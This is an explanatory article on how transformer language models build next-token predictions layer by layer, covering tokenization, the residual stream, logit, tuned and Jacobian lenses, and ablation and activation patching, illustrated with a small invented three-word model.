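# How transformer language models produce single-token words across layers

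## What a single-token word is and how a transformer predicts it

A language model is a neural network that continues text one token at a time. A token may be a whole word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark. Many common English words are single tokens, which usually include the space before the word. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for each token in a fixed vocabulary. A sampling rule picks one, the program appends it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text.

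Almost every large language model in use today is a transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. A transformer is a stack of layers, about a dozen in small models and over a hundred in some of the largest, and each layer changes the numbers that the layer before it produced. After the text "The capital of France is", a competent model gives " Paris" the highest probability, but the vector that enters the first layer at the last position encodes little more than the word "is". Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of neural networks, have spent several years working out how the layers get from that vector to the prediction.

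### How a word becomes one token

Developers fix the vocabulary before they train the model, using a separate program called the tokenizer. The usual method comes from machine translation. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted byte pair encoding (BPE), a compression algorithm from 1994, so that a translation system could write words it had never seen. A system limited to a fixed list of 30,000 to 50,000 words cannot do this. BPE starts with single characters and an end-of-word marker as its only symbols. It counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in the training text, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats both steps for as many merges as the developer specifies.

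In the toy corpus from the paper's sample code, "low" occurs five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. The pair "e" and "s" occurs nine times, so it merges first, and two further merges build "est" plus the end-of-word marker. The next four merges build "lo", "low", "ne" and "new". The eighth joins "new" to "est" and its marker, making "newest" a single symbol, and the ninth does the same for the word "low" by joining it to its marker. The tenth and final merge builds "wi". The two most frequent words are now single symbols, while "widest" is still three pieces and "lower" is "low" followed by separate letters. The algorithm chooses merges by frequency alone, without a list of words or any information about meaning.

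Real vocabularies are far larger (OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, has 50,257 entries), and some developers use algorithms other than BPE, but those also rely on frequency. In *How Long Is a Piece of String?*, Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026) measured words per token for current tokenizers. For the 5,000 most frequent English words, the tokenizers of Claude and Gemini average well above 0.75 words per token, so most of these words are single tokens. The figure falls steadily as words get rarer. For 10,000 words drawn at random from the WordNet dictionary, it is between 0.35 and 0.45, or between two and three tokens per word.

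### One word, several entries

The original BPE marked the end of a word. Most tokenizers today instead attach the space to the front of the following word. The strings " table", "table" and "Table" can be three unrelated vocabulary entries, because the tokenizer only compares characters. It uses " table" in the middle of a sentence and "table" after an opening bracket or at the start of a line.

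Land and Meister (2026), in *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies*, count up to six forms per word: lower case, title case and capitals, each with and without a leading space. In cl100k, a vocabulary that OpenAI released in 2022, the phrase "to be or not to be" contains two different tokens for "to", one without the space and one with it. The word " together" may be one token with its space and two without it, "to" and "gether". cl100k contains 5,178 words that are one token in one of these two forms and several in the other. According to *On the Effect of (Near) Duplicate Subwords in Language Modelling* (2024), around 40% of the entries in the vocabularies of modern large models are near duplicates, which differ only in spacing, capitals or a plural ending.

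Developers could choose a different convention. Land and Meister tested separate codes for word boundaries and capitals, an idea they took partly from attempts to reverse-engineer Claude's tokenizer. Small models trained this way predicted English and Russian text slightly better than models with the usual duplicates, but Korean text no better. The models that interpretability researchers have mostly studied keep the duplicates, so a claim about how such a model produces "table" is about one entry, nearly always " table" with its leading space.

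Whether a word is a single token also depends on the model's vocabulary. GPT-NeoX-20B, an open model, uses a tokenizer trained on the Pile, a collection with a large share of scientific papers. According to *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), "asymptotic" is one token in this vocabulary and four in GPT-2's, while "misogyny" is four tokens in this vocabulary and one in GPT-2's. The two vocabularies are about the same size and share 73.5% of their tokens. The Pythia models, which will come up often because researchers have studied them so heavily, use the GPT-NeoX tokenizer, so an experiment that needs "asymptotic" to be a single token can run on Pythia but not on GPT-2.

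### The path of one prediction

Suppose the prompt is "The capital of France is" and each word is one token. The model first looks up each token in the embedding matrix, which holds one learned row of numbers per vocabulary item. In the largest GPT-2, each row has 1,600 numbers. GPT-2 also adds a vector that encodes the token's position in the text. Newer models such as Llama build position into the attention step instead.

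Each of the five positions now has one vector. Every layer adds to these vectors rather than replacing them, and the running total at a position is called the residual stream. Its value after a given layer is the hidden state at that layer. Each layer makes two additions to each vector.

Attention comes first, and it is the only part of the network that moves information from one position to another. It multiplies the vector at each position by learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. The dot product of the query at " is" with the key at " France" gives a score for that pair. A softmax (defined below) turns the scores for all available positions into weights that sum to one. Attention then takes the weighted sum of the values, multiplies it by another matrix, and adds the result to the stream at " is". Each layer runs many of these attention heads in parallel. A mask stops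 each position from attending to later ones, because those include the word the model has to predict.

The MLP, or feed-forward part, then works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a large matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to every resulting number, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the product to the stream. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write the whole layer in one line. With $h_\ell$ for the hidden state after layer $\ell$:

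$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell$$

The same bookkeeping works for smaller parts. *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (2026) gives each attention head its own term in the sum, namely the head's output times the slice of the attention output matrix that belongs to it. So the last hidden state is the embedding plus a long list of contributions, each with a known origin, and much of what researchers have learned about these models rests on that fact. (It does not follow that everything in the stream survives. A layer can add a vector that cancels what an earlier layer put there.)

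After the last layer $L$, a normalisation step rescales the vector to a standard size. The unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row per vocabulary item, then turns it into scores:

$$\text{logits} = W_U\,\text{Norm}(h_L)$$

The logit of " Paris" is the dot product of the row for " Paris" with the normalised vector, so it is high when the two point in similar directions. Softmax converts the logits $z$ into probabilities, for each item $v$:

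$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Adding ten to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits. If one token's logit is one higher than another's, that token is about 2.7 times as probable, whatever the logits of the rest of the vocabulary.

### The same vector, one word further on

During training, the model predicts the next token at every position at once, so the target at position $i$ is the token at position $i+1$. The vector at " is" therefore starts as the embedding of " is" and must end as a vector that gives " Paris" the highest score. *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* (Lys, Gripon and colleagues, 2026) points out that the additive residual stream makes this harder, because it carries the current token's embedding forward by default.

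In Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 26 layers, hidden states typically switched from resembling the current word to resembling the predicted next word around layer 17, about two thirds of the way up. This was measured with the logit lens, which finds the vocabulary item each hidden state most resembles and needs considerable care. In a Wikipedia passage containing the words "musical chord into the intensities", the vector at " chord" resembled "chord" up to layer 9, then "itself" for several layers, and from layer 18 on "into", the correct next word. The vector one position earlier still resembled "musical" at layer 20.

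Other work puts an important part of the change much earlier. In the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*, which introduced the logit lens, nostalgebraist reported that after GPT-2's first layer, the vector already looks more like the final output than the input. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) fitted linear maps between layers and also found a sharp rotation at the first layer, away from the input embeddings and towards next-token predictions. There is no agreed location for the switch, probably in part because the models and the questions differ between studies. A vector can have turned towards the space of predictions in general while its nearest single vocabulary item is still the current word.

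### A worked example with three words

An invented model makes the arithmetic concrete. Its stream has two numbers, its vocabulary three words, and it has no normalisation. The unembedding vectors are (1, 0) for " the", (0, 2) for " Paris" and (0.5, 1.5) for " London". The stream at the last position starts at (2, 0), and three layers add (0, 1), (−1, 1) and (−1, 0.5). Applying the unembedding after every step, and not just at the end, gives these logits, with probabilities in brackets:

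| After | Stream | " the" | " Paris" | " London" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| embedding | (2, 0) | 2 (0.67) | 0 (0.09) | 1 (0.24) |
| layer 1 | (2, 1) | 2 (0.27) | 2 (0.27) | 2.5 (0.45) |
| layer 2 | (1, 2) | 1 (0.03) | 4 (0.60) | 3.5 (0.37) |
| layer 3 | (0, 2.5) | 0 (0.01) | 5 (0.77) | 3.75 (0.22) |

For example, the cell for " London" after layer 1 contains the logit 0.5 × 2 + 1.5 × 1 = 2.5. The token with the highest logit changes from " the" to " London" to " Paris" and stays " Paris" from layer 2 on, so layer 2 is the settling layer of this prediction.

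Because the embedding and the layer outputs are added together, each final logit can also be split into their contributions. The 5 points of " Paris" are 0 from the embedding, 2 from layer 1, 2 from layer 2 and 1 from layer 3. For " London", the same sum is 1 + 1.5 + 1 + 0.25. Layer 1 added more to " Paris" than to " London", but " London" led after that layer because it started a point ahead. Every layer in the example adds more to " Paris", so the lead of " London" in the middle row doesn't mean that one layer promoted it over " Paris" and a later layer reversed this. The " London" vector happens to lie between the other two, and the stream passes close to it on the way. Real models have thousands of dimensions and tens or hundreds of thousands of vocabulary items, so there is far more room for such coincidences.

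Normalisation that only rescales multiplies all three logits by the same factor, which changes the probabilities but not their order.

### Why researchers choose single-token words, and what that leaves out

When a word is a single token, the model predicts it at one position, and we can follow its logit from layer to layer. When a word is split into several tokens, its probability is the product of their probabilities, and the model computes the later tokens in later passes, at other positions, with the first token already in the input. The first token is also often ambiguous. If "together" is split into "to" and "gether", a high logit for "to" is consistent with both "to" and "together", and there is no single layer at which the model selects "together".

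Single-token words also help researchers study how models combine fragments into words, a process called detokenization. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) fed models words such as "table" twice, once as the usual single token and once artificially split into " ta" and "ble". They used the hidden state from the intact word as a reference for what the split version should produce. This comparison isn't possible for words that the tokenizer always splits, because they have no single-token version.

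The simplification is not quite perfect even for whole words. A model that outputs " table" may still go on to "tableau", and only the next token shows whether the word has ended. This is why leading spaces distort calculated word probabilities, as Oh and Schuler show in work cited by Land and Meister.

The larger drawback of studying only single-token words is that it excludes most words. Busigin and Pinter started from 338,850 candidate words in three English lists. GPT-2's tokenizer has 7,521 of them as single tokens, Pythia's 8,651, Llama 2's 8,933 and Gemma 2's 28,006, so between 2% and 8% remain. These percentages somewhat overstate the loss, because the longest list comes from raw web text. The excluded words are the rare ones, the technical terms and most names, and Busigin and Pinter concede that these are arguably the words for which detokenization matters most. The names that remain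 differ between tokenizers. GPT-2's has "Schwarzenegger", "Kaepernick" and "Timberwolves" as single tokens, presumably because the web pages used to build it contained a lot of American news and sport, while GPT-NeoX's splits each of them into four or five tokens. A comparison between model families is limited to an even smaller set, the words that are single tokens in every vocabulary involved.

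Single-token words are also, by construction, frequent words, so a model has been trained to predict them far more often than rarer words. If an experiment finds that the prediction of " Paris" settles at an early layer, that may be weak evidence about a surname that appeared only a dozen times in training.

Most of the evidence also comes from English. German joins words into compounds like "Abwasserbehandlungsanlage", a sewage treatment plant, which no vocabulary of ordinary size will contain as a single token. Chinese, Japanese and Thai put no spaces between words, so the unit of study, a word with its leading space, has to be redefined for them. Roberts and colleagues found that the number of characters per token differs markedly between languages, and that these differences did not track how common a language is on the web.

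## Reading the predicted word from intermediate layers

The table for the three-word model applied the unembedding after every layer, although the model itself uses it only once, at the end. On a real model this procedure is known as the logit lens. For the hidden state $h_\ell$ after layer $\ell$:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{Norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

It needs no training, because the normalisation and the matrix $W_U$ are the model's own. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, spell out what it leaves out. If $F_k$ is everything that layer $k$ adds to the stream, the model's real output is

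$$\text{logits} = W_U\,\text{Norm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} F_k\Big)$$

and the logit lens sets the sum to zero. In the three-word model, the stream after layer 1 is (2, 1), and layers 2 and 3 together add (−2, 1.5). The lens drops that addition, so it puts " London" first, while the full model ends on " Paris". It shows what the model would output if the remaining layers added nothing.

In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist ran the lens on the 48-layer GPT-2 as it read the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the early top guess was "oreceptor", and later layers replaced it with the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", the abstract continues with "billion". The model's early guess was " million", which is wrong but sensible, and its final prediction was a comma.

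The lens was not guaranteed to work. A network could rotate the whole vector at every layer and still compute the same output. The lens would then return gibberish until the last layer, even though no information had been lost. nostalgebraist gave two reasons why this mostly doesn't happen in GPT-2. First, each layer adds to the stream, so the coordinates tend to stay the same unless training favours changing them. Second, weight decay, a standard training penalty on large weights, favours many small changes over one big one.

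Even on GPT-2, the lens can miss information the model has. In one test, the model read a sentence about what people mean by "plasma" and then the start of a parallel sentence, up to "when people say". It correctly predicted " plasma", but the lens ranked that word low until the last few layers. The hidden states at the word's first occurrence preserved it unusually well. Attention probably copied it to the last position only in late layers, and a lens applied there can't show what is still stored at another position.

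### Turning lens output into numbers

Reading the top guesses by eye is impractical for thousands of prompts, so researchers reduce each layer's output to a few numbers. The simplest is the rank of the final token, meaning where the lens ranks the model's top output token at each earlier layer.

The token's rank also gives its first and last crossings. The first crossing is the earliest layer at which the token reaches some threshold, such as the top ten or first place. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, also record the last crossing, after which the token never drops below the threshold again. When the threshold is first place, the last crossing is the settling layer. The two crossings can be many layers apart. For example, if " the" is the top guess at layer 1 because it is common, then loses first place and regains it near the end, its first crossing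 is layer 1 and its settling layer is close to the last. A study that reports only first crossings will therefore tend to make common words appear to settle earlier than they do.

The other two measures use the whole distribution. With $q_\ell$ for the lens's probabilities at layer $\ell$ and $p$ for the model's final ones:

$$H(q_\ell) = -\sum_v q_{\ell,v}\log_2 q_{\ell,v}, \qquad D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q_\ell) = \sum_v p_v \log_2\frac{p_v}{q_{\ell,v}}$$

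The first is entropy, which is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. Here are the values, in bits, for the three-word model:

| After | Top token | Rank of " Paris" | Entropy | KL from final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| embedding | " the" | 3 | 1.20 | 2.33 |
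| layer 1 | " London" | 2 (tied) | 1.54 | 0.90 |
| layer 2 | " Paris" | 1 | 1.12 | 0.10 |
| layer 3 | " Paris" | 1 | 0.81 | 0 |

Entropy rises from the embedding to layer 1, then falls. The distribution right after the embedding is concentrated on the wrong word, so low entropy alone doesn't mean that a prediction is nearly finished. KL divergence also reflects changes among lower-ranked words. At layer 2, the top-ranked word is already the final one, but the KL divergence from the final distribution is still 0.10 bits.

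Nostalgebraist claimed that GPT-2's first layer turns the input into something closer to the output. The original plots used KL divergence to compare every layer with the final distribution, and the input looked very different from everything after it. But KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, and commenters suggested comparing every layer with the input instead. In that comparison, the jump at the first layer was still there but far smaller. The input token often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands, out of 50,257 tokens, well into the network. The first layer therefore changes the vector sharply but discards less of the input than the original plots suggested.

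### Why early layers look like nonsense

The logit lens is easier to interpret on GPT-2 than on some other models. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model released in 2021, Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions before layer 21, even with a variant of the lens that keeps the model's last layer. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, two models from 2022, the top prediction in more than half the layers was often the input token rather than a plausible next word. Lys and colleagues found the same in the lower layers of Gemma-2-2B. In the middle layers, a logit lens may therefore show the next word in one model and the input token in another.

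One cause is that the formula replaces the later layers' contribution with zero. If those layers add a vector that is far from zero on average, the model has learned to rely on that addition, and without it $W_U$ is applied to inputs unlike those in training. Another cause is that the coordinates drift. A few dimensions of the residual stream have very large variance, and they are spread unevenly over the layers. In Pythia-12B, two of them appear at layer 4 and dominate the later layers. Even with those two removed, the statistics of the hidden states change steadily from layer to layer, and in many models they change sharply at the last one.

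Belrose and colleagues also measured a systematic bias in the logit lens. They averaged the probability of each vocabulary item over a large body of text, once with the lens and once with the model's real output, and took the KL divergence between the two averages. It was 4 to 5 bits for most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, compared with 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of Pythia-160M and Pythia-12B, two models of very different quality. The logit lens therefore overrates certain tokens regardless of the prompt. If such a token loses its lead at a later layer, this may be because the lens's bias has faded, not because the model has added information from the context.

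### The tuned lens

The remedy that Belrose and colleagues proposed is a small correction for each layer, trained while the model itself stays frozen:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The vector $b_\ell$ replaces the zero with a learned constant, roughly the average of what later layers add. The matrix $A_\ell$ converts the coordinates of layer $\ell$ into those of the last layer. Training adjusts both to minimise the average KL divergence $D_{KL}(p\,\|\,\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell))$ from the model's final distribution $p$.

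The correction $A_\ell$ is trained to match the model's output rather than the word that actually comes next in the text, so training doesn't reward it for learning facts about language that the model doesn't have. It is also fairly small, with 2.6 million numbers per layer in the largest GPT-2, compared with about 80 million for a separate unembedding. Training takes 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each.

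On models of up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens and predicted text better at every depth. A correction trained for one layer usually worked on neighbouring layers too, though somewhat less well. A lens could also be reused after the model was trained further. One fitted to LLaMA-13B worked about as well on Vicuna-13B, a chat model built from LLaMA-13B, as a lens fitted to Vicuna directly. The largest gap between the two lenses was 0.3 bits per byte on ordinary text, and they did not differ significantly on chat data.

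### A lens that supplies the answer

Training creates a new problem because the lens can learn the computation that later layers perform. Suppose we fit a tuned lens to the single prompt in the three-word model. The best $b_1$ is (−2, 1.5), exactly what layers 2 and 3 add, and $A_1$ can stay the identity. The lens then moves (2, 1) to (0, 2.5) and returns " Paris" at layer 1, with the model's final probabilities, even though layers 2 and 3 have not run yet and the stream after layer 1 is still closer to " London".

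A real lens trains on millions of contexts and can't memorise each one, but it can learn regularities. If hidden states that contain "a colour is needed" usually lead to " red", the lens can output " red" as soon as it detects that a colour is needed. When a hidden state contains almost nothing useful, the safest output is the average word distribution over all text, which ranks common words highest.

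That last possibility matters for the work of Gupta and colleagues, who found with the tuned lens that the top guesses in early layers are mostly very common words. The logit lens mostly gives rare tokens in the early layers of the same models. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to a flaw in the logit lens, and they are probably right, given its poor record in early layers. But the tuned lens could also be wrong, and they checked it in two ways.

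They first compared each token's average probability under the tuned lens, at several layers of Pythia-6.9B, with its average probability in the final output. The two matched closely, so the lens doesn't give common tokens more probability overall than the model does. The check is limited, though, because a lens that ignored the hidden state and always returned the average output would pass it perfectly while ranking the same common word first every time.

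The second check is more informative. KL divergence gives most weight to frequent events, so the correction might have learned to handle common tokens well and everything else badly. To test this, Gupta and colleagues trained their own lens and cut the contribution of one token, " the", to the training loss by a factor of 1,000, which made it comparable to that of tokens ranked 101st to 1,000th in frequency. In Pythia-6.9B, " the" remained the second most common top guess in early layers, while other tokens in that frequency range were the top guess far less often.

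So the dominance of " the" doesn't come simply from its own weight in training. But Gupta and colleagues changed the weight of only that token. The other nine of the ten most common tokens kept their full weight, and a correction that raises " a" and " of" might also raise " the", since all three are likely in similar places. Reducing the weight of all ten at once would be a stronger test. Gupta and colleagues also point out that every layer's lens trains on the same loss, while common words dominate only in early layers. We'd expect this if the model starts from common words, but also if the early hidden states hold little information and the lens defaults to overall word frequencies. The two explanations are hard to distinguish on this evidence, and they may not be very different, since in both cases the early layers contain little information about the next word.

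Activation patching, which copies hidden states from one run into another without using a lens, gives some support to the tuned lens results. In each of three models answering multiple-choice questions, the two methods placed the change from collecting the options to choosing among them at about the same layer, but they did not in Llama 3 8B.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, built a lens at Anthropic that also multiplies the hidden state by one matrix per layer, but they calculate the matrix from the model instead of training it to match the output. Suppose we nudge one number in the hidden state at layer $\ell$. The later layers carry the change forward, and every number in the final hidden state moves a little. The table of all these sensitivities is the Jacobian matrix. It differs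 from prompt to prompt, so the team averaged it:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{JacobianLens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{Norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The average runs over 1,000 prompts, over every position $t$ in them, and over every position $t'$ from $t$ to the end of the text. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the logit lens. This holds in the three-word model if we treat the additions of layers 2 and 3 as fixed, because any small change to the stream after layer 1 then reaches the end unaltered. The Jacobian lens therefore returns " London" after layer 1, whereas the tuned lens returned " Paris".

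Because $t'$ covers later positions as well, a high score means that the hidden state makes the model more likely to produce a word at some point from here on, not necessarily as the next word. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), which Anthropic requested from an outside researcher, notes that including later positions accounts for most of the measured gain, and that versions using only the current position beat the logit lens only mildly. The review also explains that a trained lens picks up whatever tends to accompany a concept by the final layer, including things that later layers have yet to compute. The Jacobian instead measures the effect of a tiny nudge, which doesn't cause new computation in those layers, so it stays closer to what the vector holds now.

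The three lenses gave different results in Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a prompt whose answer, "red", depended on identifying the planet Mars. (Gurnee and colleagues number layers from 0 to 100, as percentages of depth.) The tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 on. The Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also gave "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below layer 58 it returned fragments such as "vah" and "valea". Across six sets of prompts with a known intermediate word, the Jacobian lens recovered that word most often on every set, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. The tuned lens recovered it least often, and almost never when the next token was a full stop or a line break.

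Many of the words the lens found never appeared in the prompt or the answer. For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. When the team swapped the "spider" component of the hidden states for the "ant" component, the top answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 two-step prompts like this, such swaps made the substituted word's answer the top one in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 in Opus 4.5, the lens showed 21 first, then 42 about eight layers later on the same scale, and 49 only near the end.

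In the first third of the network, this lens's output is mostly noise, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the model or the lens is responsible. In the middle layers, the output matches the coming token only some of the time, and the match rate rises steeply in the last few layers. The lens is therefore poorly suited to finding the layer where a prediction settles, but better suited to finding what the model works out on the way to it.

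### Attempts to replicate it

The reviewer's team fitted the lens to Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using 25 prompts of 128 tokens, and considers the core claims replicated, though results varied by task. The lens worked on multilingual prompts and prompts with typing errors, and arguably on word association, although the scores there looked poor. It failed on poetry and arithmetic, perhaps because of experimenter error or because the model is weaker. On two-step facts, swapping in a new final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate word. The reviewer suspects the questions were too easy because they used pairs such as France and Paris, which are closely related in the model's vector space.

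The Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens on GPT-2 in an independent re-implementation by a self-described beginner. The author fitted the Jacobian lens to GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) on 30 text sequences, then used 60 held-out prompts to measure the median rank each lens gave to the token the model finally predicted. The logit lens's median rank was between 1 and 43 at every layer. The Jacobian lens's was in the thousands in early layers and between about 5 and 38 in the last two, and it was worse than the logit lens's at all 11 layers. For GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters), the author counted one win for the Jacobian lens in 23 layers and dismissed it as a rounding error, but the ranks given for that layer, 221 for the Jacobian lens and 220 for the logit lens, would make it a narrow loss.

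The obvious explanations account for only part of the gap between the Jacobian lens and the logit lens. Refitting on 150 sequences changed little, and according to the reviewer, 10 prompts worked almost as well as 1,000 in Anthropic's own tests. Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity reproduced the logit lens exactly, as it should, which makes a simple coding error less likely. The Jacobian lens is not meant to recover the next token, but it also did worse than the logit lens on the tokens one to five places further on. Leaving the first 16 positions of each text out of the average improved the typical early-layer rank from 8,320 to 1,937, and leaving out the first 32 improved it to 408, which is still far worse than the logit lens. Unusually large vectors at the start of a text may distort the average, and the Qwen team skipped the first four tokens for that reason.

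GPT-2 is also the model on which the logit lens works best, and nobody in this test looked for unspoken intermediate words, which are the main finding in Claude. So the result is a good reason to check the Jacobian lens before using it on small models, but it provides little evidence about "spider" in Sonnet 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly with large production models and left open whether small ones have anything similar.

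### Concepts longer than one token

All three lenses end in $W_U$, so they can only return single tokens. If a model represents "prompt injection", the list of top tokens may contain "prompt" and "injection" separately, and the reader has to put them together. Averaging the two vectors doesn't help, because "black hole" and "hole black" would get the same average.

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) describes Concept Lens, a two-stage method. First, an existing lens supplies likely first tokens of a phrase. In one example, when the prompt to Llama 3.1 8B describes the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, the Jacobian lens ranks "black" eighth at layer 24. The model then receives the prompt and that token and completes the phrase, which yields candidates such as "black hole".

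The second stage produces a vector for each candidate. Gong and colleagues give the model an instruction to keep the candidate in mind, followed by the unrelated sentence "The capital of France is Paris". They take the hidden states at that sentence, subtract their usual values, and average the differences. They then convert this average to the layer under study and compare its direction with that of the original hidden state. Finally, they rank the candidates together with ordinary vocabulary items.

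Single-token words allow a clean test of the second stage because the right answer is known. Gong and colleagues took 500 words that are one token in each of five models, split each word in two ("airport" into "air" and "port"), and built a vector from the pieces. They then compared this vector with the Jacobian lens directions for the 500 intact words. The closest match was the right word in 98.0% to 99.8% of cases, depending on the model. Using the first piece alone, or the mean of the two pieces, gave the right word in at most 66.8% of cases.

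These figures are for a multiple-choice test with 500 options, in which the method already has the pieces of the word. Reading an unknown concept from a hidden state is much harder. On 2,400 prompts with an unstated concept of several tokens, the full method placed that concept in its top ten for 23.1% to 61.9% of prompts, depending on the model and on which lens supplied the opening tokens. When the researchers added the right concept to the candidates by hand, the range rose to 80.2% to 98.8%. Most failures therefore occur because the first stage never proposes the right phrase. Another weakness of that stage is that the model has access to the whole prompt when it proposes phrases, so a good candidate may come from solving the puzzle again. Only the second stage compares the candidates with the hidden state.

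### Why a readable word need not be in use

A lens can find patterns in a vector that later layers don't use. A trained lens, in particular, can easily pick up a feature that accompanies the right answer but plays no part in producing it. To test for this, Belrose and colleagues found the directions in the hidden state that most affect the tuned lens and removed them from the model's own hidden states. Removing these directions also tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output. This supports the lens on average, but any particular reading could still reflect a feature the model doesn't use.

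Gurnee and colleagues found a clear case in which a word was readable but the model did not use it for one task. They gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages, with different tasks. "Spanish" appeared in the Jacobian lens about equally often whatever the task. When they replaced the component for "Spanish" with the one for "French", the model named the wrong language, and when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when the task was to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish.

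A model can also use information that the Jacobian lens does not show. When the same model continues a text with lines of fixed width, it breaks the lines at about the right column, so it must keep some count of the characters. No numbers appeared in the lens during that task. Numbers did appear when the researchers asked for the count directly, and changing them changed the answer. At any one layer, the part of the hidden state that the lens can put into words accounts for at most a tenth of the variance, so an empty reading is poor evidence that the model lacks the information.

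## Removing, swapping and patching layers

A lens can't establish what later layers use, so researchers also change something inside the model while it runs and measure how the prediction changes. The simplest change is an ablation, which replaces the output of one part (a layer, an attention head or an MLP) with uninformative values.

### Removing and reordering layers

Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros. For a whole layer, this means that the hidden state passes to the next layer unchanged, as if someone had deleted the layer from the stack. In the three-word model, where every layer adds a fixed vector, the results take a few sums:

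| Removed | Final stream | " the" | " Paris" | " London" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | (0, 2.5) | 0 (0.01) | 5 (0.77) | 3.75 (0.22) |
| layer 1 | (0, 1.5) | 0 (0.03) | 3 (0.66) | 2.25 (0.31) |
| layer 2 | (1, 1.5) | 1 (0.07) | 3 (0.52) | 2.75 (0.41) |
| layer 3 | (1, 2) | 1 (0.03) | 4 (0.60) | 3.5 (0.37) |
| layers 1 and 2 | (1, 0.5) | 1 (0.30) | 1 (0.30) | 1.25 (0.39) |

Removing any single layer leaves " Paris" as the top word, even though layers 1 and 2 each contribute 2 of its 5 points. Removing both makes " London" the top word. An unchanged top word therefore shows only that the remaining layers were enough to keep it ahead. Probabilities are more sensitive to removing a layer. Without layer 2, the probability of " Paris" falls from 0.77 to 0.52.

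Zero is also an odd value to substitute. If layer 2 lowers " the" by a point on nearly every text, as it does here, the layers after it have almost never received a stream without that change. Mean ablation substitutes the layer's average output over many texts. This keeps the constant part of the output, much as the tuned lens does with its learned constant, and removes only what the layer adds for this text in particular. If layer 2 added (−1, 0.2) on average, mean ablation would give a final stream of (0, 1.7). " the" would stay at 0, and " Paris" would get 3.4 instead of 3.

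Resample ablation replaces a part's output with the output the same part produced on some other text. The substitute is a vector the model actually produces, but it carries information from an unrelated text, so the result depends on which text is used. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) drew substitutes from 15 alternative prompts and found that they needed a fairly large sample to keep the noise down.

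Researchers can also swap two neighbouring layers without removing any. In the three-word model this has no effect, because the order of the terms doesn't change a sum. In a real model, each layer computes its addition from the stream it receives, so swapping layers 12 and 13 tests how much layer 13 depends on layer 12 running first.

### Copying a hidden state from one run into another

Activation patching replaces an internal value in one run with a value from a second run on a chosen prompt, usually one that differs from the first in a single respect. Suppose a model with 30 layers completes "The capital of France is" with " Paris" and "The capital of England is" with " London". Every word is one token, so the positions in the two prompts line up, and we can score the answer with $m$, the logit of " Paris" minus the logit of " London".

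The clean run is the one on the France prompt. The researcher stores all its hidden states and finds $m = 4$. The altered run, on the England prompt, gives $m = -4$. The researcher then runs the England prompt again, but overwrites the hidden state at " is" after layer 20 with the stored one from the clean run, and lets the last ten layers compute as usual. If $m$ comes out at 2.4, the share of the effect restored is

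$$\frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{altered}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{altered}}} = \frac{2.4 + 4}{4 + 4} = 0.8$$

Repeating this at other positions and depths gives a map of where the difference between the prompts is located:

| Position | embedding | after layer 10 | after layer 20 | after layer 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| " of" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| " France" / " England" | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
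| " is" | 0 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 1 |

Much of this table is fixed in advance. The row for " of" must be zero because the mask hides later words from that position, so its hidden states are identical in both runs. Copying the embedding of " France" turns the altered prompt into the clean one, so the share must be 1. It must also be 1 for the final hidden state at " is", because copying that state copies the output. The four cells in the middle are the informative ones, and they show that in this model the information that decides the answer moves from the country's position to the last position between layers 10 and 20.

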